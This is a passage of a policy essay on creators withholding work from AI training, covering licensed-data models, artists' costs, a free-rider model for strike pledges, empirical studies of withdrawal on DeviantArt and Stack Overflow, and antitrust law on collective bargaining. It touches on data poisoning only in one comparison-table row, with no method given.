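Some developers have trained models only on material they believe they are allowed to use. The Pile, an earlier public collection that included Books3, went offline after criticism of its copyrighted contents. Its replacement, the Common Pile, holds eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. Kandpal and colleagues, who built it, trained two models called Comma on it in 2025. They reported that these performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text.

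The comparison shows that a developer could lose every copyrighted book and news article and still build a useful model. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether permitted text would be enough for the best models of 2026. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a smaller model, TinyComma, trained only on the Common Pile. TinyComma beat other open models of its size on standard language tests but did worse than the larger Comma models and models trained on legally riskier data.

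*Apertus* (2025), a Swiss language model, was trained on web text that excluded everything from sites that had since blocked the main AI crawlers, including pages copied before the block. This removed more tokens from English text than from text in the other languages, so strikes and blocks are probably most common among English-language publishers.

Strict rules about permission can exclude a lot of training text. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), built for a Dutch language model, leaves out works under Creative Commons licences that prohibit commercial use or altered versions. It also leaves out works whose adaptations must be shared on the same terms, because its builders assumed that this condition might apply to the model itself. Much of the work that artists share freely carries one of these conditions. Companies willing to accept more legal risk have more text to use, so they lose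 less in a strike.

### Pictures and styles

Image generators may be able to do without the work of many artists if they have enough other pictures. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences. Few of the pictures came with useful captions, so the researchers used software to write them. In a human evaluation, their largest model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a much larger collection taken from the web.

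In *Art-Free Generative Models*, Ren, Materzynska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on pictures from which they had tried to remove all art, then gave it a few examples of a chosen style. People judged its imitations comparable to those of models trained on large amounts of art. The generator had already learned from photographs what herons, rivers and light look like, and lacked only the manner of drawing them. If that holds for commercial models, a company might still be able to offer most styles after a strike by nearly every illustrator in the world, provided it could get a few examples of each.

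In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) compared how often artists and celebrities appeared in training collections with how well a generator could imitate them. They estimated that imitation becomes reliable after a few hundred pictures. An illustrator with 150 drawings online might therefore stay below that threshold by keeping new ones back. This would protect her from being imitated by anyone who types her name into a generator, though the developer would not notice the loss. Reposts also count towards the total, so a popular artist may pass the threshold with fewer drawings than she thinks.

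People can also teach a new style to an image generator that has already been trained. In *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), Gal and colleagues described a method that captures a subject or style from three to five pictures, and others have since made this easy to do. An illustrator who wants to prevent it has to hide almost everything she makes, which a working artist can't do. For most illustrators, withdrawal is therefore much better at keeping their style out of a general model than at stopping a determined imitator.

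### What developers use instead

A developer that loses a work can often replace it, for example by buying licences, paying people to make new examples, or generating examples with another model. Data Leverage predicts that AI companies will use licensed, private and synthetic data so that they depend less on the public. Vincent thinks this moves bargaining power towards people with scarce data but does not eliminate it.

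Microsoft reported that synthetic text made up about 40 per cent of the data for the first stage of training Phi-4, a small language model it released in 2024. Text acquired from other sources made up about 10 per cent. The developers generated much of the synthetic text from passages in web pages, books and code, so they still needed human work. They needed less than they would have without synthetic text, because they could produce many exercises from one passage.

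Substitutes limit how much a strike can cost a developer. In the embroidery example, ten artists withheld 600 pictures. If the developer can buy 600 new ones from other people at $100 each, the strike costs it at most $60,000, no matter how badly the model would draw the style without them. The ten artists could ask for more only if nobody else knew the stitches well enough to draw them, or if buyers cared that the pictures came from the region. A reporter who is the only witness to an event is in an even stronger position, at least until another site repeats the story.

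## What withdrawal costs creators and the public

The ten embroidery artists could hold back their 600 pictures only if they could manage without whatever the pictures earned them. The developer could buy replacements and carry on, while each artist might keep losing customers until the strike ended. The bargaining argument's third premise, that enough creators can afford to stay out, therefore depends on what creators get from the sites they would leave. It also depends on whether each expects the others to leave.

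### What a creator gives up

After Meta confirmed in 2024 that it trained AI on Instagram pictures, the artist Eva Toorenent said she was still on Instagram because most clients found her work there. She said in Creative Bloq's *Artists stand up for their rights against AI threats* that "leaving now means losing significant income". Yuchen Liu, an illustrator in Iowa City, distrusted Instagram and Facebook but still relied on existing platforms, according to Corridor Business Journal's *The future of art and AI*. According to InternetUA, many of the artists who left Meta in 2026 gave up their main way of finding clients.

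An artist can download her pictures from Instagram, but she can't take her followers to another site. Dawson (2026), in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*, reports that Emma Shapiro and her lawyers are fighting the loss of her archive, her audience, her professional visibility and a space for public debate after Meta deleted her account against her wishes. An artist who deletes her own account in protest loses much the same things, without a company to take to court over the loss.

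On DeviantArt, artists take commissions, sell high-resolution downloads and original characters, and charge for monthly subscriptions. Games and animation companies recruit there, and students use the site to build portfolios for art school. The best-known members can earn tens of thousands of dollars a month, according to *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024). Few members earn that much, but a student who closes her account may miss a chance of work without ever knowing it.

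Partial withdrawal has drawbacks too. An illustrator who moves her portfolio behind a login keeps out search engines as well as AI crawlers, so an art director looking for heron illustrations won't find it. She may also lose a way of proving that she made the pictures herself. Some artists surveyed in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) feared false accusations of using AI, and one now records the making of most pieces as evidence. Nancy Chen, a Canadian potter who posts videos of herself at work, worries that they will be used to train AI, 凤凰网 reports. A potter in her position has to show her process to convince buyers, but doing so also exposes it to AI developers.

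Hobbyists who withdraw their work mostly lose contact with other people. The queer artists whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed often made art as gifts, and many met other artists on Twitter, Reddit or Discord. One said she came to understand she was queer through fan fiction and fan art. A hobbyist who shares her work only in person gives up little income, but a stranger in another town can no longer find it and write to her.

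Staying on a platform can also harm creators. In September 2026 the New York artist Andrew Scott wrote to someone who was imitating him with AI, and the imitator admitted starting from Scott's work. One of the videos had 50 million views. Scott explained how this hurt his livelihood, and the imitator then unfollowed him and carried on. An artist who expects to be copied like that has less to lose by leaving, but an imitator can still use any pictures already saved.

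### Who can least afford it

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, and asked most of them for evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio. Art was the main source of income for three quarters of those who answered that question. Fifty-four per cent said AI had reduced their income, 75 per cent said it had reduced their job security or steady business, and 90 per cent said it had cut their opportunities to earn. These percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and told people that the survey was about effects on the workplace, which probably attracted artists with complaints.

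Even so, the answers point to a difficulty for strike organisers, because the artists with the strongest grievance have already lost work and so have less money to live on while they stay away. In the same survey, 57 per cent said AI had weakened their bargaining power with clients and bosses. Only 12 per cent belonged to a labour organisation, which might have spread the cost of a strike among its members.

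Artists with direct access to buyers can leave online platforms more easily. Some respondents sold at conventions, many of which ban AI art from their stalls, and one illustrator had clients who chose her partly because she doesn't use AI. An illustrator and printer said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers. Artists who can't travel to conventions can't fall back on sales there. A quarter of the respondents were disabled, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that art may be a more accessible career for disabled people because so much of the work is outside salaried jobs. When that work comes through online platforms, leaving them is a greater sacrifice for these artists than for others.

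### Why each illustrator might wait for the others

An illustrator who could afford to leave a platform might still prefer to stay while others leave. Suppose 10,000 illustrators sell work through one platform, and leaving would cost each of them $2,000. An illustrator who earns $40,000 would lose that much if she made half her sales there and a tenth of those buyers didn't follow her elsewhere. Suppose also that the company will make a concession worth $5,000 to every illustrator, including those who stay, only if at least 6,000 leave.

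As a group, the illustrators should clearly strike. If exactly 6,000 leave, the strike costs the strikers $12 million and brings all 10,000 illustrators a total of $50 million. For any one illustrator, the outcome depends on what the other 9,999 do. The last column of the table shows the outcomes under a pledge that binds signers only once 6,000 people have signed.

| Others who leave, or sign the pledge | She stays | She leaves, with no pledge | She signs the pledge |
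|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,999 | $0 | −$2,000 | $0 |
| Exactly 5,999 | $0 | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| 6,000 or more | +$5,000 | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |

Without a pledge, she does better by leaving only in the middle row, where her departure brings the total to 6,000. In the other two rows, she loses $2,000 by leaving. If p is the probability of the middle row, leaving costs her $2,000 in every case and gains her an average of $5,000 × p. On self-interest alone, she should leave only if p is above 40 per cent.

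Her real chance is far lower. If each of the others independently has a 60 per cent chance of leaving, which is about as favourable as independent choices can be, the expected number of departures is almost exactly 5,999. But the actual number could easily be 5,950 or 6,050, and the chance of exactly 5,999 is about 0.8 per cent. Leaving is then worth about $41 to her on average and costs her $2,000. Economists call it free-riding when people enjoy a shared benefit and leave others to pay for it.

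The pledge removes the loss in the top row, and with it the fear of leaving alone. If only 3,000 people sign, nobody has to leave, so an illustrator risks nothing by signing, even if the campaign fails.

It doesn't deal with the bottom row, where 6,000 others have signed and she would be $2,000 better off not signing. Among the outcomes in which the pledge would take effect if she signed, hers must be the deciding signature more than 40 per cent of the time for signing to pay. If all 10,000 decide privately and each is equally likely to sign, signing and not signing become equally attractive when that likelihood is about 47 per cent. The pledge then collects around 4,700 names and fails, even though everyone would have been better off if it had succeeded.

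Organisers can do better by publishing a running total. When the count stands at 5,990 on the last evening, undecided people know that their names matter. Requiring all 10,000 signatures would remove the temptation to let others strike, since nobody could benefit from a strike she hadn't joined, but a single refusal would then prevent the strike. Organisers also have to make sure signers keep their word. Anyone can see whether a public account is still posting, but an artist who opens a new one under another name would be harder to catch.

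The example leaves out other motives for joining real strikes, such as anger, loyalty to friends or a wish to have no part in AI training. It also assumes that leaving costs everyone the same. If 3,000 of the illustrators were hobbyists who could leave at no cost, any of them who cared about the concession would have no financial reason to stay, and organisers would need only 3,000 of the rest.

### How many people withdraw

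*How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey in which 30 per cent of respondents in the United States had stopped using a technology company's products, or changed how they used them, because of the company's values or conduct. Respondents described two obstacles, losing touch with people and having no alternative to switch to, and artists describe the same ones.

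In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) take the 30 per cent as a sign that data leverage has many potential supporters. They add that strikers may find it hard to keep going, because withholding data from a personalised service makes it worse for them. The 30 per cent also covers protests of any size against any technology company, whereas the illustrators' strike needs 60 per cent of the 10,000 illustrators to leave the same company at once.

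Lin studied how artists responded to DreamUp, the image generator that DeviantArt launched on 11 November 2022. By default, members' work was available for AI training unless they opted out. DeviantArt reversed the default two days later, but many artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists, whose fantasy scenes and characters an image generator can imitate, with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, who had less to fear from it. All had made work good enough for the site to feature before 2021, and none labelled any work as AI-generated. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the launch, so Lin treated the gap that opened afterwards as DreamUp's effect.

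Over the following 13 months, the digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works than they would have if they had followed the craft makers' trend. They had averaged 1.43 works a month, so the loss is roughly one picture per artist every three months. The estimate comes from a method designed for counts, which suits these data because about 70 per cent of the monthly totals are zero. A simpler method gave a 12 per cent drop, which was not statistically significant. The craft makers also posted slightly more after the launch, so part of the gap may come from their increase.

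The clearest result came from 1,467 of these artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. The digital artists among them cut their output on DeviantArt by 24 per cent relative to the craft makers, but their output on Instagram did not change significantly. They were still making pictures but kept them off the site that had alarmed them. Meta later confirmed that it was also training on the work they posted to Instagram, the larger network.

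Lin found no detectable rise in the share of digital artists who stopped posting. Artists may have cut back rather than left, but the study would have missed people who closed their accounts before data collection began, ten months after the launch. Artists whose earlier work had drawn the most downloads or favourites didn't hold back significantly more than others, and artists didn't seem to be saving their best pictures for elsewhere. In the slides for *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2025) reports that the remaining pictures drew as many views and favourites as before, so the artists had not lost their audience to AI pictures. Lin attributes the withdrawal to anger or fear of future competition.

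Two earlier studies, both summarised by Lin, found larger effects. Huang, Fu and Ghose (2023) estimated that artists on LOFTER published 40 to 50 per cent fewer works after the site introduced its image generator in March 2023. The reduction persisted after LOFTER withdrew the tool. This is a problem for the bargaining argument, which depends on strikers bringing their work back in return for a concession.

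Peukert and colleagues (2024) studied a stock-image site that had released a dataset of 25,000 pictures for AI research. Photographers whose pictures were in it cut their uploads by 40 per cent and became more likely to leave. Professionals and popular photographers cut back the most. What creators lose by withdrawing depends on what the site does for them, so this finding need not contradict the idea that people who live from their work have the most to lose. Losing a little exposure on one image library is bearable if clients come from elsewhere, and most of the artists in Lin's study also had accounts on other platforms.

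These artists acted without an organiser, a pledge or a demand, so the studies measure how creators react to AI training rather than how many would answer a call to strike. For 2026, there is no estimate even of that reaction. InternetUA reports that many of the artists who left Meta don't plan to return because they believe the existing terms still don't protect their copyright. Reporters naturally hear more from people who announce they are leaving than from those who quietly start posting again.

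### What readers and learners lose

Artists learn by looking at one another's work, and Lin points out that beginners can't study pictures withheld from DeviantArt. Readers without an account also lose access to locked fan fiction, and some programmers who look up a question on Stack Overflow find a protest message where the answer used to be.

Stack Overflow also shows how quickly a public source of knowledge can shrink without a strike. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to the others. Users' ratings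 of posts didn't change significantly. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, so the site was losing more than beginners' questions.

In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but it was concentrated among newer users. Developer communities on Reddit showed no decline. The researchers think social ties kept people there, which fits what the protest survey and the artists' interviews suggest about leaving. People find it easier to give up a site they use for answers than one where they know each other.

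These studies provide little evidence about whether strikes work, because the programmers who stopped posting were not on strike and could get their answers from the chatbot. Readers shut out by a strike may have nowhere else to go. The decline also did not visibly hold AI developers back, since chatbots have become far better at programming while the supply of new public answers has shrunk. The studies do show that a fall in contributions affects the public first. People without access to a good chatbot notice the missing answers at once, while AI developers are affected only when they next train a model, if at all.

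Deleting old work harms the public more than withholding new work does, and it puts less pressure on AI developers. A programmer who deletes old answers takes them away from readers, but the developers keep the copies they already have. If the programmer only stops writing new answers, readers can still use the old ones. Strikers who care about readers have good reason to leave their existing work up and withhold only new work, or to move their archive somewhere that people can visit but crawlers can't.

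### Old copies and new developers

Critics of withdrawal also worry that it could keep new companies from getting the data they need to build models. Meta already holds years of Instagram pictures, while a company founded in 2027 would have to start from whatever is still online, which might not include the strikers' work. In Vincent and Hecht's simulations of a data-rich incumbent competing with a small rival, a company holding a tenth of the data performs as well as one that had all of it and lost nine tenths. A strike can therefore hurt a newcomer even if the incumbent escapes it by keeping its copies.

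By the learning-curve formula, this handicap is small when the strikers are a random mix of creators, and larger when they make most of the work on one subject, as the embroidery artists do. Withdrawing work on a scarce subject gives strikers the most bargaining power over companies that lack that work, but it also gives the greatest advantage to companies that already have it.

Some old copies are public, however. Common Crawl doesn't edit its published files, and a newcomer can download them as easily as Google can. The advantages of established companies are the posts and conversations stored on their own services and the money to buy licences. New work that a creator never publishes is unavailable to every company, so withholding it doesn't favour the established ones in the way that deletion does.

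Longpre and colleagues warned in *Consent in Crisis* that the spread of restrictions was closing much of the open web to academic and non-commercial projects as well as to companies. Universities are more likely than some companies to respect a refusal. The Swiss team behind Apertus respected refusals even for pages it could already have used, while developers that ignore them lose no data. Fan and colleagues' experiments suggest that respecting refusals lowers a model's performance slightly on general knowledge but more on medical research, where academic projects might be especially useful.

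Strikers accused of entrenching the large companies can reasonably reply that they are free to refuse those companies and supply others. Vincent and Hecht call data "nonrival", meaning that many organisations can use the same copy, so an illustrator can withhold her pictures from Meta and still give them to a university. In their simulations of film and Pinterest recommendations and of image and text classification, a small competitor that received data from 20 per cent of users got at least 80 per cent of the way to its best possible performance. None of these tasks involved generating pictures, but the results suggest that a sympathetic minority could help a newcomer a lot.

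The same property makes such a gift hard to control. If the university publishes its dataset, Meta can download it too, so the illustrator needs a contract limiting who may use the pictures, and someone able to enforce it. Not every creator will want to make an exception. The photographers who cut their uploads by 40 per cent were reacting to a dataset released for research.

Strikers can also reply that the companies caused the shortage by training on work without asking. Lin's results partly support this, since artists kept posting where they had not yet been alarmed and held back where they had. If people knew that nobody would train on their work without permission, some would probably share more. The LOFTER study suggests this would take time, because artists there still held back after the company withdrew its tool.

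Their remaining argument concerns work that will never be made. One illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey had watched younger artists give up because they saw no future in art, and a costume designer was planning a doctorate in another field. If training without consent drives people out of the profession, the public will lose pictures whether or not anyone strikes, and a few years of locked portfolios may be justified if they prevent this. The argument fails if the strike changes nothing, because the artist has then withheld her work from her audience as well as from the developers, and her audience is more likely to miss it.

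## From withdrawal to a negotiated agreement

An artist who has withheld her work for a year has already suffered most of the losses a strike will cause her, and she recovers them only if the company makes a commitment. The fourth premise of the bargaining argument is that someone can turn the pressure into an agreement, but nobody did so in the eight disputes between 2022 and 2026. The companies that gave way chose their own concessions, and none is reported to have signed anything.

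### What employees have when they strike

Striking employees can usually rely on arrangements that existed before the dispute. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets employees choose a union and requires their employer to bargain with it in good faith, though not to agree. The union presents written demands and may support its members from a strike fund. If the talks succeed, the two sides sign a contract that binds them for a fixed period. The Act excludes independent contractors, so it does not cover most illustrators and novelists, who are self-employed.

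| Part of a labour strike | What the creators' campaigns had |
|---|---|
| Recognised representative | Megan Wimberley called the Meta blackout, but reports mention no mandate to negotiate for other artists. Reports name no leader for the Stack Overflow protest of 2024 or the Etsy protest of 2026. |
| Defined employer | Most campaigns faced one company, though it employed none of them. Fan writers faced developers they mostly couldn't identify. |
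| Written demand | LOFTER's artists wanted one tool gone, and many on ArtStation wanted AI images banned. Reports of the Meta blackout mention no list of demands. |
| Strike fund | None reported |
| Duty to bargain | None |
| Contract | None |

Among Meta's opponents in 2026, the Norwegian media companies came closest to combining an association to speak for them, a short list of demands and the withdrawal of their work. They had the first two, but relied on a court order instead of withdrawal.

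A strike fund would be expensive for people who earn little. In the earlier example of 10,000 illustrators, each lost $2,000 by leaving the platform. Paying 6,000 strikers $1,500 each would cost $9 million, which is ten years of dues if all 10,000 paid $90 a year.

The lack of an employer is harder to fix. In *Creative Labor and Platform Capitalism*, Xiyin Tang (2026), a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that the law should treat many creators more like workers. She compares people who live on a share of YouTube's advertising revenue to Uber drivers, because both depend on algorithms they can't inspect. She defines labour as activity marked by unequal bargaining power, and concludes that creators need rules correcting that imbalance more than they need stronger property rights.

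Her argument fits YouTube well, because the company pays its creators and deals with them continuously. It is less useful to an illustrator whose picture of a heron reached a developer through an archive of crawled web pages, because the illustrator has no working relationship with that developer for labour law to regulate.

### What a data union could add

The data union that Posner and Weyl described would give creators a representative. It would also route their posts through its own software, so members could not break a strike secretly. The certification that Lanier and Weyl proposed would give the union something to sell, since a company worried about training on machine-made pictures might pay for a collection that a union guaranteed to be human work.

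But Meta could refuse posts that arrive through a union's software, and the scheme does not oblige it to negotiate. The scheme also suits Facebook users better than professional artists, whose pictures appear on portfolio sites and in clients' publications too.

Data Leverage suggests that chatbots now make organising easier, for instance by helping campaigners set up websites and communication channels. That may help a union find members, but the members would still have to agree on who speaks for them and what terms that person may accept.

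### Bargaining over information

Vincent and colleagues' 2025 paper on collective bargaining starts from an old problem in economics. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of producing one more unit, which for information is almost nothing because anyone can copy it. People who invest in making information therefore need copyright, secrecy or some other limit on copying to earn a return, unless a government pays for the work.

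The paper argues that AI weakens these limits because software can extract the useful content of a published work without reproducing the parts that copyright protects. The work may become more valuable to society while its creator earns less from it, and the firms with the most capital are best placed to profit from the difference.

The proposed remedy is an organisation that holds many people's work and sets the terms for using it. Vincent and colleagues present this as a third option for information, which is otherwise either private or available to everyone. The embroidery artists from the earlier example could place their 600 pictures with such an organisation, which might lend them to a museum and charge a commercial developer to use them.

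The organisation would need to keep the pictures away from crawlers, estimate their value and trace them after delivery. Vincent and colleagues want researchers to build tools for this, including escrow, in which a third party holds the data until both sides have met their terms. They expect companies to benefit too, because people with a stake in a model supply better data for it.

Better estimates of value would not help every creator. In the Norwegian experiments, newspapers were already more valuable than novels, and an accurate valuation would show most individual illustrators, and the developer they are negotiating with, that their work adds little to the model. Creators might do better to negotiate a rough price for the whole pool of work than an exact price for each picture.

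Some critics would rather have governments regulate AI companies directly. Vincent and colleagues reply that the companies have too much political influence, and that rules adapt slowly and are hard to coordinate between countries. However, their own plan also needs governments to confirm that joint bargaining is legal. That is a smaller request than full regulation, but the same companies can lobby against it.

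Other critics think openly available models would spread power widely enough without bargaining. Supporters of bargaining reply that the best models may stay closed, and that profiting from open ones still takes capital.

Successful bargaining could also give creators too much market power. Vincent and colleagues concede in a footnote that collective action by labour might produce "labor cartel" conditions, which would be unhealthy for markets. Higher prices for data would affect small developers and the public as well as Meta. One of their suggestions, licensing pooled work freely to everyone except the market leaders, would limit this.

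They think the legal obstacle may be the most basic, because creators who fear prosecution for acting like a cartel may never organise.

### A strike that won and was illegal

American antitrust law treats self-employed people as competitors if they sell the same service, however small their businesses are. The clearest example is a strike by about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who earned nearly all their income by defending people too poor to hire a lawyer. In 1983 the city paid them $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for work outside it.

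The lawyers formed a strike committee and resolved to take no new cases after 6 September unless their fees rose, and most of them signed a petition saying so. About 90 per cent of the regulars then stopped taking cases. Nobody could replace them, and within ten days senior figures in the justice system believed it was close to collapse. The mayor offered $35 an hour, the lawyers voted to accept on 19 September, and the city council passed the increase the next day.

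The lawyers had a committee, a written demand, a deadline and a single buyer, and they won a settlement in two weeks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then charged them with price-fixing. An administrative judge wanted to dismiss the case, reasoning that there was "no harm done". The commission disagreed, noting that the fee increase would cost the city $4 million to $5 million a year, and prohibited the lawyers from starting another such boycott.

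The lawyers lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). The court assumed for the sake of argument that the old fees were unreasonably low, that the strike had improved the defence of poor people, and that fees would not have risen without it. None of this was a defence, because competitors may not jointly fix even a reasonable price. The court also rejected an appeals court's ruling that the FTC had to prove the lawyers had significant power over the market.

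The lawyers also argued that their boycott was political expression, relying on the U.S. Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* In 1966 black citizens of Claiborne County, Mississippi, had begun boycotting white merchants in support of a long list of demands for racial equality. A state judge held the organisers and other participants liable for seven years of the merchants' losses. The Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered the boycott's nonviolent elements. These included speeches, pickets and reading out at church the names of people who kept shopping at white-owned stores.

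In the 1990 case, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the lawyers from the Mississippi boycotters by their aim. The boycotters wanted equal treatment and "sought no special advantage for themselves", while the lawyers wanted to be paid more. The lawyers remained free to publicise their cause and lobby the city, but they couldn't agree to refuse work until their pay went up.

### Leaving in protest and holding out for payment

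The distinction matters for creators because the same withdrawal can fit either category. For example, 300 painters who sell their own prints might leave Instagram together.

If painters leave because Meta trains on their pictures, and they ask for no money, their case looks more like the one from Mississippi. They are users of Meta's service who object to a policy and are taking their business elsewhere. They can urge other painters to join them, and the 1982 ruling suggests they could even publish the names of those who stay.

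The resemblance is imperfect because the Mississippi boycotters were customers claiming constitutional rights and did not compete with the merchants. Painters supply work to the platforms as well as using them, and some want to stop image generators taking their commissions. Meta's lawyers could cite the court's warning about boycotters who "stand to profit financially from a lessening of competition". Even so, a protest that demands no payment, such as Wimberley's week-long blackout, seems fairly safe.

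If the same 300 painters agreed that none of them would return until Meta paid $50 a picture, their agreement would resemble the lawyers' petition, even though each could lawfully ask for $50 on her own. It wouldn't help them to show that $50 was fair, that Meta was far richer or that they were only 300 among millions.

The painters could argue, as the lawyers could not, that they were not restraining any trade. The city was buying the lawyers' services, but Meta doesn't normally buy the pictures people post. Demanding $50 a picture weakens the painters' argument because it treats the pictures as goods for sale.

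Demands for credit or a right to refuse fall somewhere between these cases. Tim O'Brien of the Society of Illustrators called for both consent and compensation, which also falls in between. Organisers who add payment to a list of principles give a court a reason to see the whole campaign as commercial. The pledge would ease the free-rider problem, but it adds to the legal risk because it is written proof that the strikers agreed with one another.

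The antitrust risk is also greatest where a strike is most likely to hurt a developer, as with scarce test data. Ten experts in a field can quickly agree on a fee, and a company that needs their test questions can't easily replace the experts. Their legal position would be much like that of the Washington lawyers.

Some of this may overstate the danger. The FTC chooses which cases to bring, and one commissioner opposed bringing the lawyers' case because he thought it a poor use of the agency's resources. It might well ignore 300 painters. But private companies can also sue under antitrust law and claim three times their losses. Courts can be more lenient when creators pool their work to sell it rather than to withhold it. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to treat the blanket licences of music collecting societies as automatically illegal.

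Employees don't face the same problem, because Congress exempted ordinary union activity from antitrust law. Hollywood's writers and actors could therefore strike together in 2023 and win contract terms on AI.

### Exemptions in Europe

Competition law in the European Union also treats most self-employed people as businesses, so an agreement between them on fees can be illegal. The European Commission set out exceptions in its *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022). Announcing them, the competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager said that self-employed people "may not be able to individually negotiate good working terms" (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2022). Daskalova points out in *Rethinking Collective Bargaining for the Self-Employed* (2022) that the guidelines apply to people who work alone in any trade, not only those who work through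 digital platforms.

Hogan Lovells' *Working together* describes two kinds of protection from competition law for collective agreements. Agreements by people whose situation is comparable to that of employees fall outside competition law. The Commission has also committed not to enforce the law against agreements by people who are not comparable to employees but are in a clearly weaker bargaining position than the company they face. This commitment does not change the law, so a company might still challenge such an agreement in a national court.

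An illustrator who draws to order for one publisher could benefit from the competition law exceptions for collective agreements. Her position is less certain if she wants to license a picture she has already finished. According to Cuatrecasas' *New Guidelines on collective agreements for self-employed persons and competition law*, the exceptions cover working conditions, including pay, and exclude people who make their money by exploiting assets. A licence for an existing picture looks more like income from an asset than pay for work.

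The Commission has also committed not to act against collective agreements that authors and performers make under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which entitles them to appropriate and proportionate pay when they license their rights. This helps only if the developer wants a licence. A company that relies on the copyright exception for text and data mining isn't seeking one, so it has no reason to negotiate.

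### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no comparable exception for creators, but a bill in Congress, the *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026*, would create one for musicians. It would let independent musicians negotiate jointly with large music platforms and with companies that develop or deploy generative AI. It would also let them jointly refuse to license their music, which is the kind of agreement that the lawyers' case makes legally risky. To qualify, a musician or songwriter would have to own copyrights and either have earned less than $1 million from licensing them in the previous year or count as a small business.

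The bill's wording may undermine the part about AI. It protects musicians' coordination only if that coordination is reasonably necessary for negotiating with a "Dominant Online Music Distribution Platform", defined as a listening service with more than $100 million a year in music revenue. Only such platforms and qualifying musicians may take part in the negotiations. Read literally, these conditions exclude an AI company that runs no music service, and perhaps also a professional negotiator whom the musicians hire. The negotiations must also cover more than price, so the bill would not protect musicians who wanted only a higher fee.

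The bill would not help illustrators or novelists, although the Authors Guild supports it, according to the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, in *Congresswoman Ross Introduces Legislation to Support Independent Musicians* (2026). Ross introduced it in May 2026 and again on 10 June, when it went to the House Judiciary Committee. An earlier version, the U.S. Congress' *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2023* (2023), lapsed, and this one will too unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

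In March 2026 the Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress consider a broader antitrust exemption that would let rights holders negotiate payment from AI companies collectively. The law firm Baker Botts, in *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that such negotiations could raise antitrust concerns unless Congress authorises them.

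But the White House also recommended that the legislation not address whether or when a developer needs a licence. The administration believes that training on copyrighted work is legal and wants the courts to settle the matter. Under such a law, creators could legally bargain together, but developers could still ignore them. The musicians' bill likewise protects musicians who ask for talks but doesn't require an AI company to attend.

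State governments might offer another route. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply when a state deliberately replaces competition with a system that it supervises. Vincent and colleagues suggest that states could use this rule, known as Parker immunity, to allow collective bargaining over information. A state could in theory approve an illustrators' association and oversee the rates it negotiated. The White House recommendations might block this because they would stop states from regulating AI development, and an AI company could argue that setting the price of its training data is a way of regulating AI development.

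## Labour strikes, crawler blocks, data poisoning and switching services

Self-employed illustrators who agree with each other to withhold pictures until a company pays may break competition law, and the company may not need their pictures. Creators and users have tried other kinds of pressure that require neither a court nor a licence. The table compares four of them with the data strike.

| Tactic | What people withhold or change | How many it needs | What it costs them | Effect on past use | What it has won |
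|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | New or existing work | Most of the people who supply a subject | Audience and sales | None on trained models | A few changes to future terms |
| Labour strike | Work for an employer | Most of the people the employer could hire | Months of pay | Some control over old work that a studio licenses later | Signed contracts |
| Crawler block | Access to a website | One site owner to block, many to affect a model | Little, unless the site vanishes from search | None | Possibly some publishers' licences |
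| Data poisoning | The content of published files | One artist to shield a style, perhaps 100 pictures to distort a subject | Time and some picture quality | None | No known concession |
| Switching or coordinated use | Which company gets money or data, or how people use a service | 10 to 20 per cent of users in simulations, far fewer for some narrow aims | Usually little | None | Better results in simulations, no known agreement |

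### Labour strikes

About 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America stopped work in 2023. Their strike lasted 148 days, according to Rutgers University. Actors in the union SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days, according to the union's *Voting Open* (2023). Because the strikers withheld labour rather than data, studios couldn't make most new programmes but could still have licensed their existing scripts and films to an AI developer during the strikes.

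The writers won firm rules on how studios use AI. Studios may not use it to write or rewrite scripts, according to GameSpot's *Everything Hollywood Writers Got In Their New Contract*. The studios also promised to tell writers when material they give them involved AI, and not to require them to use AI tools, as The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* recalled in 2026.

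The 2023 contract settled very little about AI training. The union reserved the right to argue later that the contract or other law forbids training AI on writers' material, and the law firm DLA Piper (2023) listed this provision among the key terms. But the provision didn't oblige studios to ask writers before licensing their scripts.

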